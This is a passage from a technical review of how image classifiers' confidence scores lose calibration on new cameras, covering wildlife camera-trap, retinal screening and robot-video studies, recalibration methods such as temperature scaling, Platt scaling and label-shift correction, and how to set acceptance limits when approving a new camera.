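Inoshita and colleagues also tested selective prediction, in which the classifier handles only the pictures with the highest scores and people check the rest. Keeping the top half of the Wakayama pictures raised accuracy from 59% to 81.5%, and the researchers see the method as a practical way to use the classifier in a difficult region. However, the classifier was still slightly less accurate on that half than on the full set of pictures from Mie. With half the pictures from each region referred to people, 1.3% of the accepted ones were wrong in Mie and 18.5% in Wakayama. A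 project that planned its checking around the Mie results would let through about 14 times as many errors in Wakayama as it expected.

Dussert, Chamaillé-Jammes and colleagues (2023) reported more encouraging results in *Beyond accuracy*. They trained five types of network on 368,786 animal crops from DeepFaune, a collection built by more than 50 partners, mainly in France. They tested the networks on pictures from three separate wildlife studies: 100,266 from a reserve in the Pyrenees, 8,106 from a national park in the French Alps and 99,750 from a national park in Portugal. They calculated the ECE with 20 bins.

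On the Portuguese pictures, the best network, ConvNeXt, had an ECE of 0.024, and the second best had 0.050. MobileNet, a small network that can run inside a camera, had 0.343. All five networks were trained and tested on the same pictures, so the choice of network can greatly affect calibration. Across the three test sets, the more accurate networks also tended to be better calibrated.

Most of the networks were somewhat overconfident. For the three most accurate networks, nearly the same temperature worked best on all three test sets. Using one temperature per network across all three sets reduced the ECE by 38% on average. The later journal version, *Being confident in confidence scores* (2024), describes temperature scaling as optional.

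Calibration also depended on how the researchers combined the frames of a burst. Averaging the logits worked best, with an average ECE of about 0.012, while averaging the scores made the results underconfident. For example, if a two-class detector scores one frame 0.99 and the next 0.5, the average score is 0.75, but the average logit corresponds to a score of 0.91 because the 0.99 frame counts for more.

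### Why the two wildlife studies may disagree

Dussert and colleagues chose the shared temperature by minimising the average ECE on the same three test sets they used to measure the 38% improvement, so that figure does not show how well temperature scaling would work on a fourth. The best temperatures for the separate sets were close together, which is stronger evidence that it would. A stricter test would fit the temperature on two of the sets and apply it to the third.

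The networks were also trained on very different ranges of equipment. DeepFaune includes many camera models, with different settings, flashes and image processing, and the three outside studies may well have used cameras similar to some of those. When Inoshita and colleagues held out Wakayama, they trained on photographs from one region and video from another. These came to at most 7,188 crops, about 2% of the number in the European training set.

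The difficulty of the new pictures probably matters too. In the European study, the best temperatures agreed most closely for the most accurate networks. In the Japanese study, the classifier was wrong on 16% to 18% of the pictures in two regions and on 41% in the third, Wakayama. A temperature that suits the first two regions will suit Wakayama only if the scores there fall about as much as the accuracy does. The classifier's very confident mistakes there suggest that they did not.

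The results are compatible. A temperature may carry over when a network trained on many cameras does about equally well in each new place, and fail when accuracy drops sharply. Neither study varied training data, network and difficulty separately, so it is unclear which matters most. Dussert and colleagues advise practitioners to fit a temperature on their own test data and reuse it later. The Japanese results are a good reason to recheck that temperature on a new camera type before relying on it.

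### Retinal cameras

Several studies of diabetic eye disease have trained a model on one public collection of retinal photographs and measured its calibration on another. In *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026) trained a small classifier on top of each of three pretrained networks, leaving the networks' own parameters unchanged ("frozen"). Each classifier decided whether a photograph showed disease serious enough for a referral.

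They trained on APTOS, a set of 3,662 photographs taken with several cameras at an Indian hospital. The outside test set was MESSIDOR-2, which has 1,744 photographs of 874 patients at a French hospital, all taken with one Topcon camera model. They fitted the temperature on APTOS and applied it unchanged to MESSIDOR-2. The ECE values and Brier scores were all calculated after temperature scaling, and ECE used ten equal-width bins. The APTOS results come from photographs left out of training in each round of cross-validation.

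| Pretrained network | AUROC: APTOS | AUROC: MESSIDOR-2 | ECE: APTOS | ECE: MESSIDOR-2 | Brier: APTOS | Brier: MESSIDOR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | 0.985 | 0.915 | 0.014 | 0.109 | 0.044 | 0.127 |
| RETFound | 0.984 | 0.697 | 0.018 | 0.086 | 0.049 | 0.185 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.981 | 0.745 | 0.022 | 0.149 | 0.052 | 0.182 |

MedSigLIP, RETFound and EfficientNet-B0 had similar calibration on APTOS. On MESSIDOR-2, all three were overconfident, by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points in most bins. Temperature scaling barely helped there, lowering the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.004 for MedSigLIP and 0.014 for EfficientNet-B0, and raising it by 0.002 for RETFound. In five-grade disease classification, MedSigLIP's ECE rose from 0.029 on APTOS to 0.216 on MESSIDOR-2.

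RETFound had the lowest ECE of the three on MESSIDOR-2 but also the lowest AUROC and the highest Brier score. Poyrazer and colleagues explain that many of its scores were close to 0.5, and its accuracy on those cases was close to 50%. As with the constant detector described earlier, the low ECE did not make the scores useful. Pretraining on 1.6 million retinal images did not help RETFound here, though the researchers point out that users are meant to retrain the whole network.

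The share of photographs that needed a referral fell from 41% in APTOS to 26% in MESSIDOR-2. This drop alone would make predictions of serious disease overconfident and predictions of no serious disease underconfident, so it is unlikely to explain why the networks were overconfident in most bins. It also cannot explain the fall in AUROC. The country, patients and graders changed too, so the new camera is only one of several possible causes. APTOS already contained pictures from several cameras, but this evidently was not enough variety to keep the scores calibrated.

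Mardhani (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, found an even larger failure in moving from APTOS to another public collection, DDR. Mardhani also froze RETFound and trained several kinds of final layer on its output, including one designed to account for how far a picture is from the training data. On 366 APTOS validation photographs, this version had an AUROC of 0.971 and an ECE of 0.029. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because Mardhani chose this version for its high sensitivity. On 1,878 DDR photographs, without retraining, the AUROC was 0.583 and the ECE was 0.217. The classifier missed 616 of the 844 eyes that needed a referral.

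Prevalence was similar in the two sets, at 42% and 45%, so it can explain very little of this. Final layers that Mardhani trained on DDR itself could classify the same DDR photographs from RETFound's output, with AUROCs of at least 0.86 and ECEs of at most 0.022. Most of the failure therefore came from moving the classifier from one collection to the other. But the study compared whole collections, so we can't tell from it whether the cameras caused the failure.

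Referring the least certain 20% of cases to a doctor left no missed cases among the rest on APTOS, but on DDR it left 519 among the photographs that the classifier kept. Recalibration could not have fixed this classifier, because it ranked the photographs only slightly better than chance.

A classifier can also fail at referral even when it appears to rank cases well. Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, trained networks on EyePACS photographs from the United States and tested them on APTOS. With nothing referred, their baseline network had an AUROC of 0.87 on EyePACS and 0.94 on APTOS, so APTOS appeared easier. Referring the more uncertain APTOS cases should have raised the AUROC on the remaining cases, but it fell to 0.91 with half the cases referred and 0.82 with 70% referred.

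The researchers traced the fall to a group of healthy eyes that received very high scores for disease. Referring uncertain cases removed many correct predictions but left these confident mistakes, which made up a growing share of the remaining predictions. Accuracy was less affected, averaging 90% over all referral rates, compared with 86% when the network handled every case. Referral still helped somewhat, but users who expected the most confident predictions to be the safest would have been misled.

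Another of their networks had an ECE of 0.104 on APTOS. Srivastava and colleagues compared methods only on the new collection, so this figure does not show how much calibration worsened. They ran a similar test with chest X-rays from two American collections, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, where the ECE averaged 0.205 over five conditions. A difference in prevalence may account for much of that error, since positive labels made up 46% to 59% of the training data but only 2% to 12% of the test data.

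Two of the remedies tested made referral work much better on APTOS. One refers the same proportion of positive and negative predictions, starting with the least certain, without changing the scores. The other trains the network to ignore differences between the two datasets. It reduced the ECE from 0.104 to 0.039 but needs unlabelled images from the new source during training.

### Stable sensitivity and specificity

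The best evidence that a classifier can work across cameras comes from VeriSee DR, a commercial program for detecting diabetic eye disease. In *Cross-Camera External Validation for Artificial Intelligence Software in Diagnosis of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Tsai, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) tested it on 1,407 photographs from three clinics in Taiwan, taken with three camera types. They compared these cameras with the Canon model used in an earlier trial of the program. Sensitivity is the share of eyes needing a referral that the program flagged, and specificity is the share of the other eyes that it did not flag.

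| Camera type | Photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canon CR-2 (earlier trial) | – | 95.0% | 89.9% |
| Topcon TRC-NW400 | 477 | 89.4% | 94.2% |
| Topcon TRC-NW8 | 459 | 94.7% | 90.4% |
| Kowa nonmyd 8 | 471 | 95.7% | 89.3% |

Neither measure differed significantly between the four. The patients in both the test and the program's local training data were Taiwanese, so population is less of a confounder than in the tests between countries. But the program had also trained on EyePACS, which contains pictures from many cameras, so the three types may not have been entirely new to it. An ophthalmologist had removed the photographs too poor to grade. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the program.

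The test was also too small to rule out sizeable differences. The 95% interval for sensitivity on the TRC-NW400 ran from 81% to 98%. Its width implies that only about 47 of the 477 photographs showed disease that needed referral. When the researchers counted any sign of diabetic eye disease, however mild, specificity did vary, from 57% on the Kowa to 74% on the TRC-NW8. They suggest the program may have mistaken small camera artefacts for the tiny lesions of early disease.

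Tsai and colleagues did not measure calibration, and a classifier can be miscalibrated even if its sensitivity and specificity are stable. Sensitivity and specificity depend only on which side of a cutoff each score falls. If a new camera doubled every logit, the predicted probabilities would become more extreme, but sensitivity and specificity at a cutoff of 0.5 would not change.

Prevalence could cause the same kind of problem here. The intervals for the other two types imply about 75 positive photographs on the TRC-NW8 and 117 on the Kowa, so prevalence ranged from about 10% on the TRC-NW400 to 25% on the Kowa. If the scores were calibrated on the TRC-NW400 and the pictures within each class looked the same on both cameras, a score of 0.5 on the Kowa would mean a probability of about 0.75. The scores would therefore be miscalibrated on the Kowa, even though sensitivity and specificity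 would be identical on the two cameras.

An earlier, well-known test involved a different kind of device, an optical coherence tomography scanner, which uses reflected near-infrared light to make three-dimensional scans of the retina. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system of two networks. The first, trained on 877 scans that people had partly outlined by hand, turned each scan into a map of tissue types. The second, trained on the maps of 14,884 scans, recommended how urgently to refer the patient. On 997 new patients scanned with the original Topcon device, 5.5% of the recommendations were wrong.

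The researchers then collected scans of 116 patients from a second device, the Heidelberg Spectralis, whose scans looked very different. They retrained the first network for the new device, reused the second, and report that referral accuracy held up. This result supports adapting a system to a known scanner, but it does not show that the original system would have worked on a scanner absent from its training data. It also concerns referral errors, not calibration.

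### Robot video

Outside wildlife and medicine, *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) measured the calibration of a model that judges from video whether a robot has completed its task. The model receives the instruction and ten frames from the main camera, plus the last frame from any other cameras, and gives a score for success. Chen tested it on three sets of recordings and calculated the ECE with ten bins.

| Test set | Recordings | Successes | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
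|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a familiar robot | 268 | 41% | 0.993 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| Eight unseen settings | 459 | 57% | 0.890 | 0.148 | 0.162 |
| Clear community videos | 135 | 44% | 0.984 | 0.027 | 0.052 |

In the unseen settings, the scores were often lower than the actual success rate. The higher success rate in these settings may explain part of this. If the scores were calibrated on the familiar robot and only the success rate changed, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a success probability of about 0.65. The change in success rate would not explain the lower AUROC.

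The settings differed in laboratory, robot, scene and camera angle. They also differed in the amount of visual information, since the SO-101 recordings came with final frames from two extra cameras and those from the unseen settings did not. One of the eight settings supplied 218 of the 459 recordings, so the overall ECE may mostly reflect that setting. The familiar test was also fairly easy because some of the training recordings came from the same physical environment.

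The community videos came from public datasets whose owners had contributed nothing to the training data, yet the model's ECE on them was as low as on the familiar robot. However, Chen left out 65 of the original 200 videos, in which a human viewer could not tell whether the robot had succeeded. The remaining 135 were probably easier for the model as well. Chen recommends labelling some recordings from a new setting before choosing a cutoff for it.

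### How much of the change is due to the camera

The table lists what each study held out and what else may have affected the result.

| Study | Held out | Test data | Calibration result | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoshita and colleagues | Each of three regions | 2,452 to 5,454 crops collected per region | ECE 0.047 to 0.088; 0.021 to 0.147 after temperature scaling | Species, background, photographs or video |
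| Dussert and colleagues | Three whole wildlife studies | 208,122 images | ECE 0.024 to 0.343 in Portugal, depending on the network | Place, species |
| Poyrazer and colleagues | A whole dataset | 1,744 photographs | ECE rose from 0.014–0.022 to 0.086–0.149 | Country, patients, graders, prevalence |
| Mardhani | A whole dataset | 1,878 photographs | ECE rose from 0.029 to 0.217 | Source of the photographs |
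| Srivastava and colleagues | Whole datasets | APTOS and ChestX-ray14 | ECE 0.104 and 0.205 for the base network | Patients, prevalence; also country (retina) and labelling method (X-rays) |
| Tsai and colleagues | Three camera types | 1,407 photographs | Not measured | Patients, prevalence |
| De Fauw and colleagues | A second scanner type | 116 patients | Not measured | Patients; first network retrained |
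| Chen | Eight robot settings | 459 recordings | ECE rose from 0.032 to 0.148 | Laboratory, robot, scene, number of views |

None of these eight studies measured calibration while changing only the camera, so the size of the increases in the table is a poor guide to the effect of changing only the camera at a site. Tsai and colleagues came closest, but they reported only sensitivity and specificity. The phone and webcam experiments described earlier changed only the camera but did not measure calibration either. The mammograms in the eight-dataset comparison by Roschewitz and colleagues are a rare case in which only the scanner changes.

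## Recalibrating scores for a new camera

Recalibration leaves the trained network unchanged and adds a final step that converts its scores into better-calibrated ones. This step has only a few parameters to fit, so it needs far less data than training does. The available methods depend on whether the user has labelled images from the new camera, only unlabelled images, or none.

### With labelled images

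**Temperature scaling** divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

corrected scores = softmax(z / T)

A temperature above 1 makes the scores less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The user chooses the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the labelled images.

**Logistic recalibration**, or Platt scaling, fits two numbers to a two-class score:

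corrected score = σ(a + b × z)

Here a and b are the calibration intercept and slope, so a tester who has calculated them has already fitted the correction. Two-class temperature scaling is the same formula with a = 0 and b = 1/T.

**Isotonic regression** has no formula. It replaces each score with the height of the isotonic curve at that point.

On the held-out wildlife camera, the slope was 0.46 and the intercept was −0.21. A score of 0.9 has a logit of 2.20, so logistic recalibration changes it to σ(−0.21 + 0.46 × 2.20) = 0.69. The table shows the five scores after each method. The second row fixes the slope at 1 and fits only the intercept, which would be the right correction for a change in prevalence.

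| Correction | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.132 |
| Intercept only (−0.36) | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.128 |
| Temperature scaling (T = 2.24) | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.045 |
| Logistic recalibration | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.010 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.000 |

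Adjusting the intercept alone hardly helps, because the calibration curve is too flat. Temperature scaling fixes the slope but cannot shift the curve down, so every score stays three to five points too high.

The ECEs in the table are too low because they were computed on the same 1,000 photographs used to fit the corrections. The zero for isotonic regression is meaningless because, with five distinct scores, the method copies the observed frequencies. To test a correction, the tester needs new labelled photographs from the same camera, taken at capture events not used in the fitting. Even if the true frequencies lay exactly on the fitted line, another 1,000 photographs would give an average ECE of about 0.03 for logistic recalibration and 0.04 for isotonic regression. A result near 0.13 would mean the correction had failed. If labels are scarce, the tester can divide the events into five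 parts, fit on four and check on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the check.

#### How many labels

Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020) remark in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that temperature scaling needs very little data because it has a single parameter. In the example, with 1,000 independent photographs, the 95% interval for the corrected value of a 0.9 score runs from 0.64 to 0.73 under logistic recalibration. With 100 photographs in the same proportions, it runs from 0.53 to 0.81, which is imprecise but enough to reject 0.9.

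Isotonic regression needs more labels than a two-parameter fit because its value at each score depends mainly on images with similar scores. Only 30 of the 100 photographs would have a score of 0.9, and the interval for their estimate would run from about 0.51 to 0.85. With continuous scores, the ends of the curve would be even less certain. With a few hundred labels, it is probably better to fit two parameters. Isotonic regression makes more sense with a thousand or more, or when the diagram clearly bends.

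Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, measured the benefit of labels from the new source. They used Office-Home, which has pictures of 65 kinds of object in four styles, such as clip art and photographs. They trained a network on one style and tested it on another. The average ECE was 8.7% without correction and 10.5% with a temperature fitted to the training style. A temperature fitted to about 490 to 890 labelled pictures in the new style lowered it to 3.9%. On DomainNet, a larger set with 345 classes, the three figures were 17.0%, 16.9% and 2.0%. A change of style is more drastic than most changes of camera, but in both tests only the temperature fitted to labels from the new source reduced ECE substantially.

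The labelled images should be a random sample of what the camera takes in use, because the correction also depends on the share of them that contain an animal. In the example, that share is 46.6%. If it later fell to 10% and nothing else changed, a corrected score of 0.69 would correspond to a 0.22 probability that the image contains an animal.

#### What recalibration cannot restore

Logistic recalibration with a positive slope is strictly increasing, so it keeps the photographs in the same order and the AUROC on the held-out camera stays at 0.70. Isotonic regression can create ties, which may change the AUROC slightly, but it cannot separate animals from empty frames that the detector has confused.

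The Brier score improves from 0.239 to 0.217, still far from the familiar camera's 0.147. A user who keeps photographs with scores of at least 0.5 would now keep 288 with animals and 162 empty ones, instead of 357 and 243. No photograph now scores above 0.69, so a project that automatically accepts only photographs scoring above 0.9 would accept none. This is the right result, because scores that high were never justified for this camera.

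Temperature scaling keeps the order of the classes within each image, so accuracy does not change. With three or more classes, though, it can change the ranking of images by top score. Suppose one image has logits of 2, 1.9 and −10, and another has 1, 0 and 0. Their top scores are 0.52 and 0.58. With a temperature of 5, they become 0.48 and 0.38, so the first image now ranks higher.

### With unlabelled images

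A week's trial of a new camera may produce thousands of pictures that nobody has time to label. These pictures can show how the classifier's scores are distributed, but not how often its predictions are correct. Any method that uses them has to assume that something stays the same between the training cameras and the new one.

**Importance weighting** assumes that a given image has the same chance of belonging to the class whichever camera took it, a situation known as covariate shift. Only the mix of images then differs. The user can fit the temperature to labelled images from the familiar cameras, giving more weight to those that resemble the new camera's pictures. The weight for an image x is

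w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) and q(x) are how common such an image is on the familiar and new cameras. Park and colleagues estimate the weights by training a second classifier to guess where each picture came from. If it sees equal numbers from both sources and gives probability g(x) to the familiar one, then

w(x) = (1 − g(x)) / g(x)

A familiar image with g = 0.2 counts four times, and one with g = 0.8 counts as a quarter.

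The method also needs the two sets of images to overlap, and a new camera is likely to violate this requirement. If the camera leaves a recognisable trace, the second classifier identifies the source every time. All the familiar images then get weights near zero, and the temperature depends on the few that look odd. Glocker and colleagues' brain scans still carried such a trace after processing. The covariate-shift assumption can also fail, as with the coarse sensor that hides hairline cracks.

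Park and colleagues tested weighting on pictures of office objects from Amazon's website, a DSLR camera and a webcam. For a classifier trained on the DSLR pictures and tested on Amazon's, the ECE was 35%. A temperature fitted to the DSLR pictures raised it to 66%, and weighting did not change that. From webcam to Amazon, the ECE was 27% before scaling, 55% with temperature scaling and 54% with weighting. From Amazon to webcam, temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 44% to 27%, and weighting lowered it further to 22%. The sets were small, with 74 DSLR pictures for fitting the temperature, and the classifiers were wrong on more than half of the new pictures.

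Park and colleagues got better results from the DSLR by also training an extra layer to make the two sources hard to tell apart. This cut the ECE on Amazon's pictures to 21%, which is still too high to rely on the scores. Gong and colleagues compared two other weighting methods on Office-Home. One closed a quarter of the gap between a temperature fitted on the old style and one fitted on labelled pictures in the new style, while the other closed none of it.

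**Label-shift methods** assume the opposite, that images within each class look the same on both cameras and only the prevalence differs. The user then only has to estimate the new prevalence and apply the prevalence formula given earlier. This works well when the assumption holds. Podkopaev and Ramdas, in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), simulated a rise in the prevalence of one of two classes from 50% to 80%. Correcting with the estimated prevalence worked almost as well as correcting with the true one, and both brought the reliability curve close to the diagonal. More recent methods, such as the one in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), improve the estimate but keep the assumption.

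The wildlife example shows what can happen when a camera breaks it. On the familiar camera, the detector gives a score of at least 0.5 to 84.3% of the animal photographs and 26.0% of the empty ones. On the held-out camera, 60% of all photographs score that high. If the first two rates still applied, the prevalence π′ would have to satisfy

0.843 × π′ + 0.260 × (1 − π′) = 0.60

which gives 58%. The true prevalence is 46.6%. The held-out camera makes the detector give high scores to more of its empty frames, and the method mistakes them for animals. The resulting correction raises a score of 0.9 to 0.93, when it should fall to 0.68, and the ECE goes up from 0.132 to 0.148. With the cell classifier that Gao and colleagues tested, the error went the other way.

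Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, in *LaSCal* (2024), combine a label-shift estimate with temperature scaling. Their method works out how much more or less common each class has become, then estimates the frequency in each score bin:

1. Count the labelled familiar images in the bin that belong to the class, as a share of all familiar images.
2. Multiply by the ratio of the new prevalence to the old.
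3. Divide by the share of the new camera's images that fall in the bin.

LaSCal uses the temperature that brings the scores closest to these estimated frequencies. The researchers tested it on camera-trap pictures of 20 species, after artificially changing the mix of species. On their measure of calibration error, four networks averaged 19.4 without correction, 17.3 with ordinary temperature scaling and 14.7 with LaSCal. A method built for covariate shift also reached 14.7, so LaSCal's improvement may not have come from its label-shift assumption. LaSCal also beat ordinary temperature scaling at camera locations absent from the training data, where that assumption cannot hold exactly.

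Popordanoska and colleagues found that their error estimate needs about 4,000 images to be accurate and tends to be too high with fewer. A new camera can easily supply that many. The assumptions are a harder problem, because nobody can fully check either one without labels. In the wildlife example, 100 random labels would have exposed the mistake. Unlabelled methods are most useful when labels can't be obtained, or for following changes in prevalence on a camera that has already passed a labelled test. Jeong, An and colleagues (2026) study such a stream of images in *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift*. They use a separate calibrated classifier just to estimate the changing class proportions, so the main classifier need not be calibrated for that purpose.

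### With no images from the new camera

A manufacturer may have to ship a classifier before anyone knows which cameras customers will use. It can still make the scores more robust by fitting the correction to images that are harder or more varied than the familiar ones.

Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, prepare a classifier's scores for unfamiliar images by adding noise to the labelled calibration images. They choose ten evenly spaced levels of accuracy, from the classifier's normal accuracy down to random guessing. For each level, they search for the amount of pixel noise that lowers accuracy to that level. They then pool the ten noisy copies of the calibration images, with the original labels, and fit an ordinary correction to the pool.

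They tested the corrections on 28 other kinds of damage, such as rotation, blur and fog. Across seven ImageNet networks, isotonic regression had an ECE of 0.12 to 0.18 after fitting to clean images and 0.03 to 0.10 after fitting to noisy ones. With temperature scaling, fitting to noisy images instead of clean ones lowered the ECE for five of the networks, barely changed it for one, and raised it from 0.045 to 0.093 for another. Fitting to noisy images also helped one network on ObjectNet, which contains real photographs of objects from unusual angles and against new backgrounds.

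The noise makes temperature scaling produce confidence scores that are much too low on ordinary images. Tomani and colleagues found that its error there was about as large as with no correction, while the noise barely worsened isotonic regression. With a cutoff of 0.5, the wildlife detector is right on 79% of the familiar photographs, so its accuracy on the noisy pool would average about 65%. That happens to match its accuracy on the held-out camera. On a new camera as good as the familiar one, the same correction would probably make the scores for the detector's confident predictions too low.

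**Cameras left out of training** are a more natural source of variety. Gong and colleagues fitted one temperature to labelled pictures in styles used for neither training nor testing. On DomainNet, this lowered the average ECE from 16.9% to 7.8%. Grouping similar calibration pictures and fitting a temperature to each group lowered it to 6.4%. A developer with six camera types could do the same by training on some, fitting the temperature on others and testing on the last one.

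The plan works best when the new images lie between the kinds already covered. Gong and colleagues found the lowest errors for styles in the middle of the range from crude drawings to photographs. When photographs were the new style and drawings, paintings or infographics made up the calibration set, a single pooled temperature gave an ECE of 13.4%, worse than the 11.2% from the training styles. Calibrating on images from several daylight cameras is similarly unlikely to prepare a classifier for a thermal camera.

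Yu and colleagues let the temperature vary from picture to picture. Their method, multi-domain temperature scaling, has three steps:

1. Fit a separate temperature for each familiar camera, or other domain, that has labelled images.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts an image's temperature from the network's internal representation of it.
3. For each new image, predict a temperature from its representation and divide the logits by it.

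The software can recalibrate scores without information about which camera took the picture. In a test on microscope images of cells, the method was fitted on four experimental batches and tested on 14 others. One network had an average ECE of 13.8% with a single temperature and 5.3% with predicted temperatures. The improvement was much smaller for photographs of landmarks, where ECE fell from 10.8% to 9.8%. The theory behind the method supports the limit that Gong and colleagues observed, since it gives reason to expect good results only if the new domain resembles a mixture of the known ones.

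**Unrelated images** take the least effort. The user adds pictures that belong to none of the C classes, such as close-ups of fabric or bark, to the calibration set, labels each one 1/C for every class, and fits the temperature to the combined set. If a two-class model gives a texture a logit of 4, or a score of 0.98, that picture adds 2.02 to the cross-entropy. A temperature of 2 halves the logit, which lowers the score to 0.88 and the penalty to 1.13, so confident scores on unrelated pictures push the fitted temperature up.

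### A comparison on eight datasets

Roschewitz and colleagues compared most of these ideas in a 2025 study. They trained 420 models on eight datasets and combined five training methods with ten methods for correcting the scores afterwards. The datasets cover everyday photographs with new subtypes of each class, camera traps at new locations, chest X-rays, retinal photographs, tissue slides with different stains, and drawings in place of photographs. In the EMBED mammograms, only the scanner or its image processing changes.

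For single models, adding unrelated images to the calibration set gave the best calibration on new data for all eight datasets. The researchers used the same collection of textures each time, even for X-rays, and found that about one texture for every ten calibration images worked well. With textures added, the choice of correction method made no significant difference. Plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data.

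Density-aware calibration also did well on the scanner change in EMBED. It adjusts the temperature according to how far an image's representation lies from those of known images. Its gains on EMBED were substantial, but it had little effect on several other datasets and made some corrections worse on the tissue slides. A user with a new scanner has some reason to try it, but would need to test it on that scanner.

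Corrections that improved calibration on new data often worsened it on familiar data. This trade-off appeared on five datasets, including the retinal photographs and chest X-rays, and some corrections with textures had substantially higher errors on familiar images. EMBED was not one of the five, which is mildly encouraging for people who change only their equipment. Software that can identify which camera took a picture can partly avoid the trade-off by using the ordinary temperature for familiar cameras and the one that gives lower confidence for the rest.

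Changes to training mattered less. One option is to soften the labels, so that with four classes the true class has a target of 0.9625 instead of 1. Another is to penalise confident scores directly. Before correction, models trained with both had the lowest ECE on new data on seven of the eight datasets. After correction, no training method consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy, so a user who can recalibrate has little reason to retrain to improve calibration.

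Starting from a large pretrained network, or foundation model, made a larger difference. These models were better calibrated on both familiar and new data, whatever the correction. Their size does not explain this, because larger models tended to be worse calibrated when trained from scratch. RETFound, also a foundation model, did poorly on unfamiliar retinal photographs, but Poyrazer and colleagues and Mardhani left its parameters unchanged, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues retrained their networks for each task. The pretrained models still benefited from recalibration with textures.

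The other choice was to average the predictions of three models, which improved calibration under every correction tested. For these ensembles, the advice about textures is reversed, because adding textures often made calibration worse on new data, including EMBED, and worse still on familiar data. Averaging already makes scores less extreme, so the textures may have softened them too much. The best approach was to fit an ordinary temperature to each model before averaging. Fitting one temperature after averaging worked better on familiar data but worse on new data. Ensembles of pretrained models, with a temperature fitted to each model, were the best calibrated overall.

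These are averages over architectures, and the statistical tests also average over the test sets within each dataset. A method can do best on average and still fail on one of the EMBED scanners. The study is a good guide to what to try first on an unknown camera, but the corrected scores still need checking against labelled pictures from that camera, because temperatures fitted elsewhere have already failed on the Wakayama wildlife pictures and the search-and-rescue photographs.

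### Recalibrate, retrain or refuse

Recalibration is enough when the classifier still ranks the new camera's images well and the reliability curve rises throughout. It works best when the camera has only stretched or shifted the logits, because two fitted numbers, a scale and an offset, can fully reverse that change. If the camera has separate day and night modes, each may need its own correction.

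If the AUROC has fallen but people can still recognise the subjects in the pictures, the images contain the necessary information but the network isn't using it. Retraining with labelled images from the new camera is then the better choice. Mardhani's frozen network, for example, did far better on the DDR retinal photographs after new final layers were trained on them. Retraining changes the scores for every camera, so the tester has to repeat the calibration checks on the familiar ones too. The new camera also no longer counts as an unseen type.

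Refusing the camera is right when its pictures lack the detail the task requires, so that even careful labellers cannot agree on them. It is also right, at least for now, when mistakes would do serious harm and nobody can obtain labels. A third case is when the classifier's corrected scores never reach a level at which the user would act. On the held-out wildlife camera, discarding even the lowest-scoring quarter of the photographs would lose 12% of those with animals, compared with 6% at the same score cutoff on the familiar camera. If retraining did not improve on that, the project would have to check all of this camera's pictures by hand or buy a different camera.

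## Approving a new camera and monitoring it in use

Approving a camera means deciding which actions its scores may trigger without a human check. The wildlife project would like to accept every photograph with an animal score of 0.9 and check only the rest. If the scores were calibrated, 300 such photographs would include 30 errors. There were 33 errors with the familiar camera and 96 with the held-out camera.

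Whether 96 errors are too many depends on what an error costs. Suppose that checking a photograph takes one minute, and that finding and correcting a wrongly accepted one later takes five. Let f be the share of accepted photographs that really contain an animal. Accepting without a check saves time as long as

(1 − f) × 5 < 1

which means that f has to be above 0.80. Checking all 300 photographs would take 300 minutes. The project expects to spend 150 minutes on corrections instead, and on the familiar camera it would spend 165. On the held-out camera it would spend 480, three hours more than if it had checked everything by hand.

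### Setting acceptance limits

The project can set a limit for each automatic decision in the same way. Suppose it also wants to discard photographs that score 0.1, and is willing to check seven photographs to recover one missed animal. It should then discard them only if fewer than one in seven, or 14%, contain an animal.

| Decision | Score | Limit on the share with an animal | Familiar camera | Held-out camera |
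|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept without a check | 0.9 | Above 80% | 89% (85–93%) | 68% (63–73%) |
| Discard without a check | 0.1 | Below 14% | 10% (7–13%) | 22% (17–27%) |

The tester should compare the limit with the whole 95% interval. A camera passes a test when the interval lies entirely on the right side of the limit, as the familiar camera's does in both tests, and fails when it lies entirely on the wrong side, as the held-out camera's does in both. If the interval contains the limit, the tester needs more labels. For example, if 51 of 60 photographs that scored 0.9 contained an animal, the share would be 85%, but the interval would run from 76% to 94%. For a good chance of passing, a camera as good as the familiar one needs roughly 100 photographs in that bin, or a little over 300 labelled photographs in all.

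An upper limit on the ECE is a poor substitute. Suppose 10% of a camera's photographs score 0.9, only 68% of those contain an animal, and all its other scores are calibrated. Its ECE is then 0.022, about what chance alone would produce with 1,000 photographs, yet nearly a third of the accepted photographs are wrong. Conversely, if photographs scoring 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 together made up 45% of the total and each score was off by 0.2, they would add 0.09 to the ECE, even though the project checks all of those photographs anyway.

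The project should write down its limits before anyone sees the labels, because people may be tempted to relax a limit that an expensive new camera has just missed. If the project recalibrates the scores, it should apply the limits to the corrected scores, using photographs that were not used to fit the correction. It can also approve a camera for only some uses. The held-out camera's scores still rank photographs better than chance, so the project could use them to set the order in which people check the photographs, with people still checking them all.

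### Referring the least certain images

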